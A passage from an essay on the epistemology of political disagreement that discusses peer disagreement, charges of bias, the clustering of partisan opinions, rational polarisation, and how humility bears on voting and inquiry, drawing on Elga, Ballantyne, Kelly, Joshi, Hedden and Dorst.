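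Elga's own argument about the horse races adds to the difficulty. Suppose Ruth and Martin respected each other's judgement as colleagues before they talked about politics. When they first disagree, about the minimum wage, Ruth has to give his opinion as much weight as her own, so she can't count it as a mistake. The same is true of each later disagreement, so she never builds up the list of his errors that Elga's defence requires.

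Elga could reply that Ruth's idea of a good judge of politics was political from the start, so she never counted Martin as an equal. That is plausible for questions about souls and rights, but less so for whether immigrants commit more crime, where people on both sides can agree that reading tables correctly and having a good record of predictions matter. Neither party did better on the arithmetic puzzles described earlier, though members of each thought theirs had. Elga's defence therefore works best for moral disagreements and worst for the factual ones that seem to upset people most. He also says that when two people share much of their outlook, the equal weight view requires far more deference than most people show.

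### Dismissing opponents as biased

Ruth could also keep her confidence by deciding that Martin is biased. Philosophers on both sides of the debate about equals agree that good evidence of bias is a reason to give someone's opinion less weight. Ballantyne (2015) asks in *Debunking Biased Thinkers (Including Ourselves)* how often people have such evidence.

Ruth might argue that she is right, so Martin is wrong, and since he is neither stupid nor uninformed, he must be biased. Ballantyne rejects this argument because anyone could use it against any opponent, including one who knows far more. She might say that the evidence is so overwhelming that only bias could explain Martin's resistance. That works against the Flat Earth Society, but few political disputes are so one-sided. She might point to a known source of bias, as when a father at a school music contest insists his son played best.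 Or she might reason like the philosopher Richard Fumerton, who thinks he has more self-knowledge than many of his academic colleagues and so can sometimes partly discount their disagreement.

The bias blind spot is a problem for Fumerton's reasoning, because most people would say the same about themselves. Ballantyne compares them to a pilot working out how much fuel she has left at high altitude. Lack of oxygen makes people bad at such calculations without their noticing, so hers would seem fine to her whether or not she was impaired. She needs something like an oxygen detector before she can trust her answer. Someone who feels unbiased likewise needs evidence independent of that feeling.

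Pointing to a source of bias is safer, but people do it selectively. The father at the contest might be a professional judge trained in fairness, but people who already disagree with him are unlikely to check. They also seldom ask whether the same source of bias affects them. If Ruth discounts Martin's opinion because he reads only conservative newspapers, she has to consider what she reads.

Ballantyne traces the blind spot partly to introspection, and later experiments found that link very weak. But his argument needs only the claim that people judge their own bias poorly. A sincere claim to be less biased than most people has, on its own, at best about a 60% chance of being true. McKenna's ballot counters had some idea of their own bias, but Ruth has no series of similar decisions about immigration to look back on. If she can't show that Martin is the biased one, his disagreement counts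 against her view, although the blind spot isn't evidence that he is right.

Kelly's book *Bias* (2022) supports part of what Ruth wants to say. According to a review in *Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews*, his account holds, roughly, that a biased judge systematically departs from a norm. A bathroom scale that always reads two kilos too heavy is biased, whatever the cause. If Ruth thinks Martin's estimates of crime by immigrants are consistently too high, she is committed to thinking they are biased, even if she doesn't know how he arrived at them. Kelly concludes that people with opinions on controversial questions often have to regard those who disagree as biased. If so, some of what psychologists call naive realism comes simply from having opinions.

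However, this charge is much weaker than the usual one. It requires a pattern of errors in one direction, and it leaves open whether Martin's wishes or his newspaper caused them. It also depends entirely on Ruth being right about crime, so it cannot give her any further reason to think she is. If she uses it to discount his disagreement, she is making the argument that Ballantyne rejected. Kelly separates a pejorative sense of "bias" from a non-pejorative one, and Martin will hear the pejorative one if Ruth uses the word in a quarrel. Berker (2025), in *Comments on Kelly*, denies that the non-pejorative sense exists.

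### Opinions that come in bundles

A partisan also has a reason for doubt that does not depend on any particular opponent. Joshi's *What Are the Chances You're Right About Everything?* (2020) lists nine political issues that seem largely unrelated, including abortion, the minimum wage, guns and carbon taxes. Yet in a survey of 406 online workers, answers on these issues tended to go together. Support for a higher minimum wage correlated at 0.44 with the belief that the police treat African Americans unfairly, about as strongly as height does with weight. A single left–right dimension accounted for 44% of the variation in all the answers.

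Nobody should expect to be right about everything. If someone makes ten independent judgements and each is 80% likely to be right, the chance that all ten are right is 0.8¹⁰, or about 11%, and on average two are wrong. This is equally true of someone whose ten opinions come from both parties, so it is not a special problem for partisans.

Joshi argues from the pattern of people's mistakes. If the public took a hard physics test, physicists would mostly give the right answers, and other people's wrong answers would be scattered. In politics, answers fall into two clusters. If one party is right about everything that divides them, the other must be wrong about all of it, which is much worse than it would do by guessing. Joshi can't think of a plausible psychological process that would make people reliably wrong about abortion, guns and the minimum wage. He thinks it more likely that people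 on both sides adopted their opinions for reasons that have little to do with truth, or saw only part of the evidence.

This also limits Elga's defence of Ann. Beth's beliefs about souls may be a reason to distrust her on abortion, but hardly on the minimum wage.

One objection is that a party's positions may share a common, sound source. For example, liberals may support a higher minimum wage, affirmative action and more generous immigration rules because they care more about helping the worst-off. Joshi answers that this principle doesn't settle any of these questions without further facts. Someone who cares most about the poor could oppose a higher minimum wage because she thinks it destroys jobs. Joshi takes more seriously the psychologist Jonathan Haidt's theory that liberals base their moral judgements mainly on care and fairness, while conservatives also give weight to loyalty, authority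 and sanctity. One side could then be consistently wrong, either conservatives for giving weight to the last three or liberals for neglecting them. But a partisan would still have to show which side has the better moral foundations.

A common source would also change the arithmetic less than it seems. Suppose all ten opinions follow from one principle that is 80% likely to be sound. The chance that all ten are right rises from 11% to 80%, but the chance that all ten are wrong becomes 20%, so the expected number of correct opinions is still eight. A partisan with a unifying principle therefore has better grounds for thinking her whole list is right, but no better grounds for any single opinion on it.

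Hedden, in *The Rational Partisan*, argues that belonging to a cluster of people with the same opinions should make someone more confident that they are right about everything. In his model, some people think for themselves and do slightly better than chance on each question, while others copy all the opinions of a leader they pick at random. Suppose the independent thinkers are right 60% of the time on ten yes-or-no questions. Only 0.6% of them get all ten right, but every other combination of answers is less common (0.4% for a combination with one specific mistake). The independent thinkers therefore cluster around the truth, and the other clusters consist of people who follow a leader. Almost everyone who is right about everything belongs to a cluster, so learning that one belongs to a cluster is evidence that one is right about everything.

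The reasoning is valid, so clusters of opinions alone do not prove that both sides are irrational. But Hedden grants that any one person is unlikely to be right about everything, and a partisan can't use the model to work out which cluster is true. The model also fits large parties badly. If only 0.6% of independent thinkers hold the full set of correct opinions, a party with millions of loyal supporters must consist mostly of followers, as Cohen's experiments on party cues would also suggest.

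Another of Joshi's arguments applies even to a single opinion. *Debunking Creedal Beliefs* discusses beliefs for which being wrong does the individual almost no harm, while other people watch closely what the individual believes. These are the conditions that produce identity-protective cognition, if that theory is right, so Ruth has less reason to trust her judgement on crime rates than on which car to buy.

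### Why partisans may be more reasonable than they look

Kelly, in *Disagreement, Dogmatism, and Belief Polarization* (2008), defends people like the students in the death-penalty experiment, who found more fault with the study they disliked. *Virtuous and Vicious Selective Scrutiny* (2021) contrasts this behaviour with a dogmatism named after the philosopher Saul Kripke. Kripke's dogmatist reasons that since his belief is true, any evidence against it must be misleading, so he can ignore it. The partisan Kelly defends examines such evidence more closely, and often finds a real flaw or another explanation for the result. Kelly thinks a person's beliefs should fit all the considerations she has, and the partisan would be unreasonable to disregard what she found just because she had looked harder on one side.

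This changes once Ruth knows that she looks harder at unwelcome studies. Suppose a thorough search finds 60% of a study's flaws and a quick one finds 20%. Ruth searches a study she dislikes thoroughly and finds three flaws, then glances at one she likes and finds one. If she doesn't realise that she treated them differently, the first looks three times as bad. If she does realise it, she should estimate that each has about five flaws, so the comparison gives her no reason to prefer either. Kelly's defence therefore applies better to people who have never heard of selective scrutiny than to people who have read about it. Ballantyne similarly leaves open that people who don't know about the blind spot may often be reasonable when they dismiss their opponents as biased.

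In *Rational Polarization*, Dorst (2023) notes that people can sometimes predict how their own views will change. When he went to a liberal university in a liberal city, he could predict with some confidence that he would become more liberal. He argues that such predictable changes can be reasonable when evidence is ambiguous, meaning that it is unclear how one should respond to it. The usual explanation is instead that people copy their friends and become overconfident.

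His main example is a mental search, such as trying to complete a word with missing letters when there may be no word that fits. Finding a word shows that the puzzle has a solution, but failing to find one is ambiguous, because the solver may have missed an easy one. Suppose half of the puzzles have a solution, and she finds it in half of those. Out of 100 puzzles she solves 25, and 25 of the remaining 75 also have a solution. After a failure she should be 33% confident that a solution exists, which keeps her average confidence over all 100 puzzles at 50%. If she is unsure what to make of a failure and drops only to 40%, her average rises to 55%, but she is still more accurate than if she had never looked.

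Looking for flaws in a study is the same kind of search. If Ruth looks mainly for flaws in conservative studies and Martin in liberal ones, they can drift apart even though their searches make them both more accurate on average. This is a good reason not to treat polarisation as proof of stupidity. It does not show that actual partisans are reasonable, and it explains less well why Thaler's participants trusted welcome messages that contained no information, since those messages gave them no flaws to search for. Self-knowledge would also help, because a solver who kept a record of her failures could learn that 33% was the right answer. In politics nobody has such a record, which may be why Dorst's explanation is plausible there.

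### Humility, neutrality and action

People can lower their confidence without ending up in the middle. Christensen thinks a person may still believe something after giving an equal's opinion full weight. If Ruth starts at 95% and an equal starts at 30%, they meet at about 63%, and Ruth still thinks her view more likely true than not. A middle position also needs its own evidence. Joshi's argument counts most against people who are very confident in all of one party's positions, but he says it would be irrational for them to respond by picking four or five opinions and switching sides on them, which would be little better than reading tea leaves. He points out that partisans become partisan largely because they read only one side's sources, which they can change.

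*Peer Disagreement and Two Principles of Rational Belief* (Everett 2015) distinguishes two aims that often conflict. People sometimes want to believe whatever is most probable given everything they know, including what others think. At other times they want to believe only what their own evidence and arguments support. Ruth could argue in a debate that immigrants commit less crime, because her own reading of the figures supports it, but bet on it at much more cautious odds. Christensen grants that research may go better when people defend different theories with more confidence than they should have, but he does not think this makes their confidence reasonable.

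Doubt is not a reason to do nothing, either. In another of Christensen's examples, two doctors who consider each other equals disagree about a dangerously ill patient. One thinks diagnosis A is 65% likely, and the other thinks diagnosis B is 65% likely. The diagnoses call for different treatments, and the one for A is extremely painful. The doctors have to treat the patient even if they end up at 50%, but the first shouldn't put him through that pain just because diagnosis A is his own. If one doctor knows that the other is slightly more reliable, he should choose the other's treatment, even though his own reasoning still seems better to him. A voter is in a similar position, since staying at home also affects the result. At 60% confidence, Ruth can still vote for the policy she favours, but she has more reason to want a trial period first than she had at 95%.

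Humility can also change how people look for evidence, and in that search they depend on each other. Joshi (2025) argues in *Zetetic Intransigence and Democratic Participation* that there are neat ways to adjust one's beliefs when others disagree, but none for adjusting one's inquiries when fellow citizens refuse to moderate theirs. If Ruth reads conservative research as carefully as her own side's but Martin goes on reading only his, she must either put up with an uneven exchange or return to her old habits. Joshi thinks neither choice is fully satisfying.
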